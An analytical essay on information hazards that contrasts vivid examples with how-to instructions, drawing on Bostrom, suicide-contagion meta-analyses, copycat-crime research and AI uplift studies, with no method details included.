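# Vivid Examples and How-To Instructions as Two Routes of Information Harm

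## Information hazards, examples and instructions

Information can contribute to harm by changing what people want to do or what they are able to do. Two texts about the same harmful act, such as a suicide or an attack, can differ in this way. One is a news story at the top of a front page about someone who carried out the act. It gives the person's name and age, shows a photograph, and describes the troubles that came before and the shock that followed. It includes almost nothing about how the person did it. The other is an anonymous page that lists materials and steps and mentions no people.

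The news story presents an example, which here means a publicised act by a person the audience may identify with. The anonymous page is an instruction, meaning a description of how to do something, whether or not it shows anyone doing it.

Most readers of either text will do nothing. For those who might act, the news story mainly affects motivation, while the instructions mainly affect ability. A reader who has thought about such an act but held back may come away from the story with the sense that people like them do this, or that the act brings attention and sympathy. They have gained no new skills, so if they now act, it is because they want to more or because something that restrained them has weakened. Instructions are of little use to someone who has no wish to act, but they may give someone who had the wish but not the know-how a better chance of succeeding.

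Real texts often combine the two. A news story about a person's suicide, for example, can also describe the method in full. The World Health Organization, in *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for journalists, warns that such detailed stories "may inadvertently promote suicidal behaviour and/or model how to carry it out". These are separate effects, so an editor who removes the method from a story has dealt with only the second.

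### Bostrom's concept

Much of the vocabulary for harms of this kind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This definition can cover both vivid examples and how-to instructions, since information can harm the person who receives it or enable someone to harm others.

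According to a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, the more worrying information hazards usually involve harm to other people, although the term is sometimes used only for the subset that hurts just the person who learns the information, such as the ending of a film. The post also explains that a hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the post suggests the weaker label "potential information hazard", because otherwise the term would soon cover all of biology.

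Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes instructions that do not work, whatever their author intended. Such instructions may still injure whoever tries them, but Bostrom leaves the harms of false information aside. He also leaves aside utterances that do harm simply by being commands, such as a dictator's order to invade a country. Bare encouragement to commit an act is presumably a borderline case for a similar reason, since it tells the listener nothing new about the world.

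### Six ways of passing on a hazard

Bostrom classifies information hazards in two ways. One classification has six categories, based on the format in which information reaches someone, which he calls the mode of transfer.

A data hazard comes from specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction in a bomb may be all that "a suitably prepared developer" needs, because such a developer can work out the rest. Sometimes a rival needs even less than the idea, because a demonstration that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to repeat it and succeed. Preparation matters because the same sentence about fission can bring a physicist with a laboratory closer to a weapon, but not a teenager with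 a search engine.

An attention hazard can arise even when the ideas or data are already public, so saying that material is "already out there" is not enough to show that publishing it is safe. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm to search through, and anyone who points to the most potent ones shortens the search. His example is a defence debate that concentrates on one class of weapon. The participants mean to protect people, but an adversary who follows the debate learns which class the experts fear most. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to an idea. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it in Britain.

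Bostrom's template hazard involves information that may never have been put into words. A firm may gain an advantage from how it organises its work, and a competitor can copy the arrangement by observing it. People also model their personalities on those of others, sometimes without noticing, so a bad role model is a template hazard.

A signaling hazard arises when an act or statement reveals something about the person behind it, as when serious academics avoid a subject for fear of looking like the cranks it attracts. An evocation hazard arises from how information is presented. A vivid description can trigger psychological processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

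### Enemy hazard, role model hazard and the Werther effect

Bostrom also classifies information hazards by their effects. This second list is much longer than the first and ranges from spoiled surprises to the collapse of insurance markets. Two of its entries bear directly on examples and instructions.

Enemy hazard is the risk that an enemy or potential enemy becomes stronger by obtaining information and so poses a greater threat. Bostrom's main illustration is military research. A country develops new weapons and tactics, the other side observes them or its spies obtain the blueprints, and in the next war the country faces its own inventions. In this example, the information strengthens a side that was already hostile.

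Role model hazard is the risk that "we can be corrupted and deformed by exposure to bad role models". Bostrom lists it among the risks of irrationality and error, not the adversarial ones. It works by a kind of social osmosis, in which long exposure affects even people who know that the model is bad and would rather resist it. Most of his examples are mild, such as the advice that an aspiring stylist should not read too much trash and that parents should keep their children away from delinquent friends. The grave one is the Werther effect, in which a publicised or fictional suicide leads to copycat suicides. In Bostrom's scheme, then, the best-known case of information leading to deaths is a role model hazard by its effect, and the bad role model behind it is a template hazard by its mode. He does not present it as a case of dangerous data or a strengthened enemy.

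The name comes from Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero dies by suicide. Readers across Europe began dressing like him, and some cities banned the book for fear that they would also copy his death. The evidence is thin for the wave of suicides among young men that Bostrom says swept the continent. No reliable suicide figures exist for the period, and the known cases are linked to the novel mostly by a copy beside the body or a mention in a note. Newspapers of the time and later wrote far more about the supposed epidemic than about particular deaths, and some of them wanted to make a moral case against the book. Some readers probably did imitate Werther, but nobody can now establish how many.

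The modern research does not depend on what happened in the 1770s. The sociologist David Phillips named the effect in 1974 in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*, which compared suicide figures with newspaper coverage in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 1968 and found that suicides rose after publicised cases. Bostrom, too, bases his entry on later studies of this general kind, which link media coverage of high-profile cases with subsequent suicides.

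Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but Werther, the character in his example from Goethe, is invented. Bostrom does not discuss this mismatch. One possible explanation is that readers take a pattern of conduct from the novel, which they can copy whether or not anyone ever lived it. If so, examples differ from instructions in practice, because a fictional role model has no equivalent to a serious error in a blueprint, which will probably cause anyone who builds from it to fail.

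Bostrom catalogues possible harms, but says he does not try to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Listing enemy hazard and role model hazard in the same table therefore gives no reason to think they are equally common, and the suicide studies he cites for the Werther effect support only role model hazard. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. When a response is needed, it may be to give people more information or to choose a better format and context. He also points out that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

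### Contagion, tacit knowledge and uplift

Three further terms come from the research that does try to measure such harms.

Contagion is a rise in the rate of an act after others have seen or heard of a case of it. Suicide researchers use the word loosely. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide Contagion*, reviewed 340 publications and found that about 62% used it to mean imitation, a fifth meant only that cases had clustered together, and 11% gave no clear definition. The things writers thought passed from person to person included both a willingness to act and knowledge of particular lethal methods, so the literature has mixed motivation with ability. The psychologist Ladd Wheeler proposed a stricter version in 1966 that keeps them apart. In his account, a person is already inclined to do something but is held back by inner restraints. Seeing someone else do it without punishment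 removes the inhibition, and the person acts, without needing to have learned any technique.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice or by watching others, and that written text conveys poorly. The CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, an article on the spread of nuclear weapons, traces the concept to the chemist Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if designing these weapons depends on tacit knowledge, and the present designers train no successors, then the weapons will in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. A later generation would have to do something close to inventing them again. On this view, there is a limit to how much written instructions can help a reader who lacks the practice.

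How low that limit lies is disputed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments of AI systems have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may have created a false sense of security.

Uplift is the gain in a person's performance from using an AI system, compared with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers use the word when considering whether the gain creates or increases a risk, while researchers who study human performance use it neutrally. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five laboratory tasks. Researchers randomly assigned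 some participants to use only the internet and the others to use both the internet and the leading large language models. Uplift in such a trial is the difference in performance between the two groups. A chatbot that repeats a page the user would have found and understood anyway therefore provides no uplift, although it may still draw attention to the page.

### Two open questions

AI systems can now write laboratory instructions on request and help with experiments that go wrong, according to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of general-purpose AI. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the finding that it remains substantially uncertain how much this adds to the real-world risk of biological and chemical weapons, given the practical barriers to producing them. Despite this uncertainty, several companies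 released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* records.

The best-known evidence that publication can lead to harm comes from studies of copycat suicides and attacks. Nearly all of that evidence concerns publicity about people who acted. This leaves open whether the findings apply to instructions, in which there may be nobody to imitate.

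The main hazard of an AI-generated description of a method seems to be that it adds to the reader's ability, since it resembles the anonymous page far more than the front-page story. But unlike the page, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot's reply goes to one person, who may have just explained why they are asking.

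## Sorting a text by its form and by its effect

A chatbot's description of a method has the same form as the anonymous page, but a text's form is a poor guide to how it affects the reader.

Bostrom's labels "template" and "data" describe form, whereas motivation and ability describe effect. A template can change ability rather than motivation, since Bostrom's templates include a firm's working routines as well as role models. A firm that copies a rival's routines already wanted to make money, and the copying makes it better at doing so.

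Crossing form with effect gives four cells, each with its own typical case:

| | Mainly changes motivation | Mainly changes ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Template** | A publicised death that moves others to act | A demonstration that teaches a skill, or a working routine that a rival copies |
| **Data** | A fact about a method that makes an act seem easier, and so more attractive | A blueprint |

Publicised deaths and blueprints are the familiar cases, but a template can also teach. A video of gloved hands assembling something, with no face or voice, gives viewers nobody to identify with, yet they can learn the order of the movements and what each stage should look like, some of which is tacit knowledge. A fact can also motivate. A news item reporting that an untrained person managed a certain act in an afternoon contains no steps, so it leaves readers hardly more capable, but someone who had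 thought the act was beyond them may change their mind.

Many texts belong in several cells at once. *Copycat Crime and Copycat Criminals* (Surette, 2022), a criminologist's study, describes a dangerous car stunt that spread through a rap song and online clips. The lyrics combine the steps of the stunt with boasts about how good it looks. Thousands of driving offences followed, with some injuries and a few deaths. A count of offences cannot show whether the drivers copied the stunt because they had learned how to do it or because they had seen that it impressed people.

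### Learning an act and losing a restraint

In *Social Learning Theory*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1971) distinguished two major functions of models, meaning whatever people imitate. Models can teach observers how to combine actions into new patterns, and they can strengthen or weaken observers' inhibitions about things they already know how to do.

Bandura counted live demonstrations, pictures and verbal descriptions all as modelling, so a text can teach without the learner seeing anyone perform the task. One of his examples was an instruction manual for complicated machinery. He thought the underlying process was the same in each case, although words often convey less information than a demonstration. How far learners can use any of these depends on the skills and physical means they already have. A young child can learn how to drive a car by watching, and can even master the separate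 movements, but will still fail if too short to operate the controls.

An inhibition can weaken without any teaching. Bandura's most striking evidence came from therapy. People who dreaded and avoided certain activities became able to do them, to varying degrees, after repeatedly watching others do them unharmed. The front-page story could weaken a reader's restraint in a similar way.

Thirty years later, Bandura's (2001) *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* made a related distinction between acquisition and performance, since people do not do everything they learn. When observers see a new form of misconduct punished, they learn the misconduct along with the reasons to refrain from it. A detailed report of a foiled attack and a long prison sentence could therefore leave readers better informed about how to attempt the same thing but less willing to try. Often, though, the same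 example both teaches a behavior and weakens restraint against it. Bandura described models as "both teachers and disinhibitors" in the spread of new styles of aggression.

### How feeling able adds to wanting

A fact can make an act more attractive by making it seem easier, but only if people's sense of their own ability affects what they want to do. Bandura thought it does. In his account, people have little incentive to act unless they believe their actions can produce the effects they want. Watching someone else succeed motivates them more if they think they could do the same.

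Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, built this link into a general account of how people come to act. Intention in this account reflects motivation, meaning how hard a person is willing to try. It depends on the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel for or against it, and their perceived behavioural control, which is their sense of being able to carry it out. Armitage and Conner write in a review of the theory that people are generally more disposed to do what they believe they can achieve.

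Making an act look easy does not necessarily create a wish to do it. According to La Barbera and Ajzen (2020), in *Control Interactions in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, perceived control should in theory act as a moderator, changing how strongly attitudes and social pressure affect intention. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues make a similar prediction, that people's intentions match their attitudes more closely when they feel in control. On this reading, learning that an act is easy would matter most to someone already drawn to it and hardly at all to someone who finds it repugnant. However, La Barbera and Ajzen studied voting, household waste and energy use, so applying the idea to suicide or violence is an extrapolation.

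Suicide researchers use a related concept, "cognitive availability", which is roughly how readily suicide, or a particular method, comes to mind as an option. Florentine and Crane's *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods* (2010) distinguishes it from physical access to methods and discusses it mainly in connection with the media, which can supply technical information as well as sensational or inaccurate portrayals. A dry technical passage and a lurid story differ in form, but either could make the same method come readily to a reader's mind. Bandura reported a milder effect of this kind in children who had watched someone hit a large doll with a certain tool. They copied the action, but they also used the tool on other things more than children who had not seen anyone handle it.

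A method that comes to mind more easily may attract people who would have acted anyway. If they switch to it and the total number of acts stays the same, this is method substitution. The number of deaths can still change, because some methods are fatal more often than others. Restricting access to a lethal method can likewise reduce deaths. *Means restriction for suicide prevention*, a 2012 review of efforts to limit physical access to lethal methods, reports that many people do not look for another method when one becomes unavailable, and that those who do look choose less lethal ones.

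### From the wish to the attempt

Recent models of suicide also separate wanting to die from attempting suicide. In *The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour*, O'Connor and Kirtley (2018) propose that suicidal thoughts begin in a motivational phase, in which a person feels defeated or humiliated and sees no way out. Other factors determine whether the person acts on those thoughts in a later volitional phase.

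The volitional phase includes both access to means and exposure to other people's suicidal behaviour. O'Connor and Kirtley suggest that such exposure may lead people to imitate someone close to them, or may make suicide come to mind more readily when they are under stress. They extend this idea, as a hypothesis, to media portrayals that glamorise suicide.

If they are right, a publicised death mostly affects people who already have suicidal thoughts, and does less to create such thoughts in others. This still counts as an effect on motivation in the sense used here, because these people become readier to act without becoming more competent. In support of the model, O'Connor and Kirtley cite a study of 4,772 adolescents. Psychiatric disorder and exposure to self-harm by others most clearly distinguished those who had attempted suicide from those who had only thought about it. The finding fits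 the model but does not prove that exposure led to the attempts, since adolescents in distress may seek out friends in distress.

The three-step theory, proposed by the psychologists David Klonsky and Alexis May, makes a similar distinction. It attributes suicidal thoughts to pain combined with hopelessness, and treats the capacity to make an attempt separately. Part of that capacity is practical, meaning knowledge of lethal means and access to them. *Examining the Three-Step Theory (3ST) of suicide in a prospective study* (2021) tested the theory on adult psychiatric inpatients. Practical capability at the start of the study predicted both past and later attempts, even after the researchers controlled for whether patients had ever had suicidal thoughts. Temperament and acquired fearlessness were less predictive.

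This suggests that knowledge may affect whether people attempt suicide, not only whether they die. But the measure combines knowledge with access, and someone already planning an attempt may seek both, so the result does not isolate the effect of information. *The three-step theory of suicide*, a later review, concludes that the research so far supports the theory but notes that parts of it are hard to measure.

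### Trigger or rudder

Criminologists have similarly argued over whether the media cause crimes or only shape them. Both worries are old. Surette cites a 1728 pamphlet claiming that seeing a play, *The Beggar's Opera*, had turned an honest young man into a highway robber. A century later an American newspaper complained that crime reports let criminals still at large adopt the techniques of those in prison. The Hays Code, which Hollywood adopted in the 1930s, barred film-makers from presenting crime in a way that would create sympathy for it or a desire to imitate it, and separately barred them from showing criminal methods explicitly.

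Surette's definition of a copycat crime also allows for both, since it covers any crime whose "occurrence or form" was influenced by media content about an earlier crime. A portrayal is a trigger if it brings about a crime that would not otherwise have happened. Surette calls it a rudder if the crime was going to happen anyway and the portrayal only changes how the offender commits it. He told the television network A&E that the "ship of crime is sailing along" and the media can steer it.

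Surette thinks the media more often shape how a crime is committed than cause it. In *Estimating the Magnitude and Mechanisms of Copycat Crime* (1990), he had already concluded that the media influence criminals' techniques more than their motivation, and that a copycat is more likely to be a career criminal who commits property offences than a first-time violent offender. In *Copycat Crime Phenomenon* (1984), Pease and Love described "mode" copiers, who already intended to commit a crime and took only the method from the media.

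Research on copycat suicide instead emphasizes the example. The contrast may be real, because a career burglar presumably needs less persuading than someone ambivalent about dying. But the evidence on crime is weak. Both early studies relied heavily on anecdotes, and nobody counts copycat crimes systematically. When researchers ask adult offenders, about a quarter say they have attempted one.

Another problem is false positives, which Surette illustrates with an article from the satirical site *The Onion*. In it, experts conclude that modern robbers are still imitating an 1822 liquor-store robbery, because they too want money and use some form of transport to get away. Surette also thinks copying may help launch some juvenile criminal careers, which would make the media more of a trigger for those offenders.

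Content that shapes how someone commits a crime does not always make them more capable. An offender who copies an elaborate scheme from a film may do worse than with a simpler plan of their own.

### A chain from readers to events

A simple formula shows how these effects combine:

*expected events = people who intend to act × chance that each one tries × chance that a try succeeds*

The number of people who intend to act depends on motivation, and their chance of success depends on ability. Their chance of trying depends on both, because people hold back when they lack resolve or when they lack confidence or means.

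In an invented example, ten readers of a text intend some harmful act. Each has a 20% chance of trying, and one try in ten succeeds. The expected number of successful acts is 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2, or on average one for every five such groups of readers.

If a vivid example raises the number who intend to act by 13%, the result is 11.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.226. If readers instead receive instructions that double the chance of success, the result is 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4. With both, the result is 0.452, slightly more than the two separate increases added together would give, because the people the example draws in also have the instructions.

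For an act that nearly anyone can carry out, the order reverses, and the vivid example has the larger effect. With a 90% chance of success, the starting figure is 10 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Instructions that make every try succeed raise it to 2.0, a gain of 11%. The vivid example raises intent by 13%, which brings the figure to 2.034.

Perfect instructions multiply the number of events by one divided by the existing chance of success. This is a factor of 10 when the chance is 10%, but only 1.11 when it is 90%. Once people succeed more than about 88% of the time without help, a 13% rise in intent adds more events than perfect instructions would.

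Whether vivid examples or instructions matter more depends largely on how hard the act is for the people who might attempt it. People don't need instructions to break a window during a riot, but seeing others do it may well draw them in. Making a biological weapon is far harder. A group that wants one but lacks the skill gains little from more enthusiasm, whereas working instructions could help it a great deal if it can follow them.

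The formula is easiest to use when a text changes only one term, but the psychology suggests that texts often change more than one. Instructions that make an act look manageable might raise the chance of trying from 0.2 to 0.3 while doubling the chance of success, which gives 0.6 events instead of the 0.4 expected from doubling success alone. Candid instructions for a laborious task might put people off. If the chance of trying halves while the chance of success doubles, the total stays at 0.2. People drawn in by an example may also be less determined than those who already intended to act, and if so, 13% more people would produce less than 13% more events.

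The formula also counts only completed acts. It leaves out harm from failed attempts and treats an attack that injures one person the same as one that injures a hundred.

### Fiction and mistakes

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it seems to leave out both Goethe's invented hero and chatbots' errors. One of Bostrom's own examples suggests a way to include fiction. Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and means to obey it, but he does not know that it contains a command to drink sea water. Telling him about it may harm him. The command is presumably wrong, but it is true that the scripture contains it. Similarly, it is true that Goethe's novel contains a young man who kills himself, and learning this could harm a reader.

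But by this reasoning, a reader who learns what is on a page of useless instructions has also received true information, because the page does contain those instructions. The restriction to true information would then exclude almost nothing. It seems better to leave Bostrom's definition as it is and ask separately how much truth matters to each part of the chain.

Whether information is true matters rather little for motivation. Surette counts both real and fictional crimes among those that copycats imitate. Perceived control is a belief, which false information can strengthen as well as true information can. A chatbot that wrongly assures someone that an act is simple may make them more likely to try it.

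The chance of success depends heavily on whether the instructions are accurate, because the steps have to work. Suppose that, among ten readers, faulty instructions raise each reader's chance of trying from 0.2 to 0.3 but cut the chance that a try succeeds from 0.1 to 0.05. The expected number of completed acts falls from 0.2 to 0.15, but expected tries rise from two to three, and any of them may injure someone. Whether the errors make readers safer depends on how much harm a failed try does.

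How much an error in the instructions matters also depends on whether readers can find it. In Bandura's account, people rarely perform a new skill well the first time. They compare what they did with what they were aiming at, and then adjust. If they can repeat the task and check the result, an error may only delay them. It is more likely to be decisive when they have a single chance, or when nothing looks wrong until the end. Readers using a chatbot can also report the failure and ask for a correction, which they can't do with a printed page.

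Fiction can also contain accurate instructions. If a character in a thriller uses a method that would work, the description of the method is true information even though the character is fictional.

### Questions for sorting a text

It is best to ask these questions of each passage separately, because a single paragraph can create a route to harm that the rest of the article does not.

- Does the passage show someone carrying out the act, and would its likely readers see themselves in that person?
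- Does the act bring the person attention or sympathy, or does it end badly for them?
- Does the passage make the act seem easier or more normal than readers had supposed? A false impression counts here as much as a true one.
- Which specifics could a reader follow that they did not already know and could not easily have found?
- Do those specifics work, and if not, would the reader discover the mistake in time to correct it?
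- How likely would this reader be to succeed without the text? The closer the answer is to certainty, the less any instructions can add.

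## What studies of imitation can and cannot show about instructions

The 13% in the invented example above is a real figure, but it measures deaths, not intentions. It comes from *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a 2020 BMJ meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, which pooled studies of how suicide figures change after media coverage. These studies provide much of the best evidence for contagion, but hardly any of them measured how much information the stories contained about carrying out the act.

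### Suicides after news of a celebrity's death

The team found 31 eligible studies from Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. All compared suicides before and after media reports about real cases. The simplest directly compared one period with another. Most were interrupted time series, in which researchers use earlier figures to estimate how many suicides would have occurred without the coverage and compare that estimate with the actual count. The team rated the risk of bias as moderate in 20 studies and serious in 11, and used only the 20 in the main analyses.

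The results are rate ratios, meaning the suicide rate after the coverage divided by the rate researchers would otherwise expect. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 1.13 means 113 deaths in a period that would normally have 100. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far chance could have moved each estimate.

| What the media reported | What the researchers counted | Studies | Rate ratio | Median follow-up |
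|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| The method the celebrity used | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| Suicide in general | All suicides, for each additional article | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

The figure for general reporting is on a different scale from the other two because it gives the change for each additional article. Ten more articles would be associated with a rise of about 2%, or about 8% at the upper end of the interval. The figure also averages very different stories, some of which may protect readers. So it does not show that ordinary coverage is safe, and the researchers say they cannot exclude effects from certain types of reporting.

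The 13% may be somewhat too high, because studies with small or null results seem to be missing from the published literature. Three of the 14 studies concerned the same actor, and the ratio falls to 1.10 if two of them are left out or if studies with a serious risk of bias are added. But some of the "celebrities" were regional politicians whom most people would not have known, and including them probably dilutes the effect of a famous person's death.

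Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues propose at least three mechanisms. Readers may identify with the person who died, especially if that person had high social standing. Repeated coverage may make suicide seem a normal way of coping with difficulties. Both of these affect motivation. The third mechanism is that information about the method may influence which method a vulnerable person chooses.

Suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities, which the researchers see as some support for identification. But the studies of entertainers often covered a single death, which someone may have chosen to study because it was so prominent, and the researchers could not separate the two factors.

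### The rise that the reported method cannot explain

An example shows how much of the rise information about the method could account for. Suppose a country normally has 100 suicides a month, 25 of them (an assumed share) by the method a celebrity then uses. If the pooled ratios apply, total suicides rise to 113. Suicides by the celebrity's method rise by 30%, from 25 to 32.5, so 7.5 of the 13 additional deaths are by that method. The other 5.5 are by other methods, so suicides by other methods rise by about 7%, from 75 to 80.5.

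Information about method A cannot explain that 7%, because those people did not use method A. If the coverage influenced them, something else in it must have been responsible.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed share. If *s* is method A's usual share of suicides, then

*rate ratio for all other methods = (1.13 − 1.30 × s) ÷ (1 − s)*

| Method A's usual share | Additional deaths by method A, per 100 usual suicides | Change in deaths by other methods |
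|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | up 11% |
| 25% | 7.5 | up 7% |
| 40% | 12 | up 2% |
| 43% | 13 | none |
| 50% | 15 | down 4% |

At a share of about 43%, the rise in method A accounts for the whole increase. Above that, deaths by other methods would have to fall, as expected under method substitution.

The calculation is rough, because the two ratios come from partly different sets of studies. Ten studies supplied both figures, four only the total, and one only the figure for the same method. The studies also cover several methods and countries, so no single share fits them all. Chance adds more uncertainty: with a share of 25%, combining opposite ends of the two intervals gives anything from a 4% fall in deaths by other methods to an 18% rise. Using 1.10 for the total and keeping 1.30 for the same method gives a rise of only 3%. A better test would do the subtraction within each of the ten studies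 that counted both, using the real share instead of an assumed one.

Even the 7.5 additional deaths by method A cannot all be attributed to information. Someone who identifies with a dead singer may copy the method as part of copying the person. Others may have become more ready to act because of the story and then used whatever method was on their mind. A report can also name a method without explaining it, and most adults already know the common ones. The 1.30 figure comes from comparing the weeks before and after a death, not from comparing stories that explained the method with stories that left it out.

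Substitution could also hide part of the example's effect. If some people who would have used another method switched to method A after the news, deaths by other methods would rise by less than the number of people the example moved. The 7% would then be an underestimate.

### Who appears in the story, and how much it explains

Researchers have mostly studied differences in the person in the story. The studies in the meta-analysis differ in whether the person was an entertainer, how widely known they were, and how many deaths the researchers examined together. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2009), in *Copycat effects after media reports on suicide*, examined whether the risk depended on the social characteristics of 179 people named in Austrian newspapers and on their similarity to those who died afterwards. These comparisons are useful for studying examples, but they provide little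 evidence about instructions. None of the studies in the meta-analysis rated its news stories against reporting guidelines, whose standards include leaving out the method.

One earlier study did record instructional detail. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, collected 497 items about suicide from Austria's 11 largest newspapers over six months. Coders noted dozens of features of each item, including whether it contained a step-by-step "guide" to using a method, and found that 107 items, more than a fifth, did. The researchers then subtracted the suicide rate in each newspaper's main area during an earlier week from the rate there during the week after publication. They skipped the seven days just before publication, in case television or the internet had already carried the story.

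Items with a guide had almost no association with the change in suicides. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match, and chance could easily produce a correlation that small. Repeated reporting of the same death had a correlation of 0.12, which chance would seldom produce, and it still predicted a rise in suicides after the researchers adjusted for other features. Suicides tended to fall after stories about people who had considered suicide but not attempted it.

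This does not show that instructions are harmless. With about 490 items, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.04 to 0.14, so the guides could have mattered as much as repetition did. The researchers also counted suicides by all methods together, which can easily hide a rise in one method. They counted for only a week, but a reader can keep instructions for months. It is also unclear how much of what the guides said was new to readers.

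The same study gives other reasons for caution. Neither naming the person who died nor printing a photograph was associated with later suicides, although both should matter if identification drives the effect. Suicides rose slightly after items that gave contact details for a support service, but few people would conclude that the details caused the rise. The researchers tested more than 40 features, so a few would have looked important by chance.

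More recent work has not filled the gap. In *Sex and age differences in the association between routine suicide newspaper reporting*, Emura, Kanata and colleagues (2025) compared admissions for suicide attempts at one Tokyo hospital in the weeks before and after each of 1,205 articles about 676 incidents in four national Japanese newspapers. Average weekly admissions rose from 3.01 to 3.37, or about 12%. The researchers recorded the reported method and the person's age, sex and social standing, but not how fully each article explained the method.

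Two thirds of the patients in Tokyo had used a method that accounted for only a handful of the 771 deaths in the articles. Most patients were therefore probably not copying a method from these reports, though the reports may have affected them in other ways. Admissions did rise more after articles about rarely reported methods. The researchers suggest that this is because such methods are dramatic or violent. If so, the effect comes more from vividness than from know-how. The design is also fairly weak, since the newspapers covered a new incident about every four days, so many of the weeks "before" an article must already have contained other reports.

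Reporting guidelines tell journalists to leave out suicide methods, so changes in those guidelines offer an indirect test. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, a review with a search updated in November 2025, found that journalists described methods less often after guidelines appeared, but only three of its studies measured suicides. In Canada, *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario* found fewer depictions of methods and no change in the number of suicides. Guidelines change many features of a story at once, so neither result isolates the effect of method detail.

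### Fictional deaths

There is less evidence on fiction than on news, though fiction might offer a purer case of example because nobody has actually died. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found only 12 usable studies, six of suicides and six of attempts. Their pooled rate ratio for suicides was 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27), but it comes from two studies, one American and one Canadian, of a single Netflix series, *13 Reasons Why*. For attempts, the two better studies gave a ratio of 1.33, but the interval (0.84 to 2.09) is too wide to show whether attempts rose. They also found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished.

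Studies of the series cannot separate the effect of example from the effect of instruction, because young viewers received both together. The series followed one identifiable teenager through to her death, presented seeking help as futile, and suggested that a suicide might benefit other people. It also showed the method explicitly, until Netflix removed the scene. Critics objected to all of this.

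An older German series portrayed a student's suicide in its first episode and spent the other five on the search for reasons. Researchers found more suicides by the same method after the broadcasts, but they counted only that method, so nobody can tell from their figures whether more young people died or whether some who would have died anyway used this method instead of another.

*The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986), by Gould and Shaffer, is the best-known early study of fiction. Gould and Shaffer counted suicides and attempts by teenagers in the New York area in the two weeks before and after each of four television films. Attempts averaged 14 before the broadcasts and 22 after, and suicides exceeded the predicted number after three of the four films. They thought it unlikely that the rise came only from hospitals becoming more alert to suicidal teenagers.

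These are small numbers from one city, and the later review rated the study as having a serious risk of bias. The review also includes a study by Berman, which found no clear increase in suicides after three television films in the United States, two of which Gould and Shaffer had examined. An earlier meta-analysis had found no evidence that fiction leads to imitation. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues criticise it for mixing experiments with population studies, and suicides with symptoms of depression, and for leaving out several key studies. But their own pooled figure covers only one series, so it does not measure the effect of fiction in general.

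### What attackers copy

Researchers dispute whether mass violence is contagious at all. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, reviews studies whose results conflict partly because they address different questions. One team found that mass killings cluster in time, as expected if they are contagious. Another used a different definition and model and found no more clustering than chance would produce. A third found that shootings increase news coverage, but that news coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. Individual attackers do sometimes model themselves on earlier ones, and they seem to copy mainly the form of the act, such as its technique, target or timing. That resembles Surette's rudder more than his trigger. Surette thinks copying is rarer in violence that expresses a person's feelings than in property crime, because the motivation for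 such violence is scarce. Copying the form of an attack does not show that the attacker needed to learn it, since someone may imitate a well-known attack to resemble the person who carried it out.

### Coincidence or cause

The main problem with all the population studies is that nobody knows whether the people who died had seen the coverage, so something else may have raised the suicide rate in the same weeks. Resemblance can also mislead badly in a single case. Mohiyeddini describes the trial of a Texas mother who had killed her children, in which prosecutors suggested that she had followed an episode of a television drama. No such episode existed, and an appeal court reversed her conviction. Mohiyeddini also argues that people who are already unwell may seek out stories that match their thoughts, so exposure may result from their state rather than cause it.

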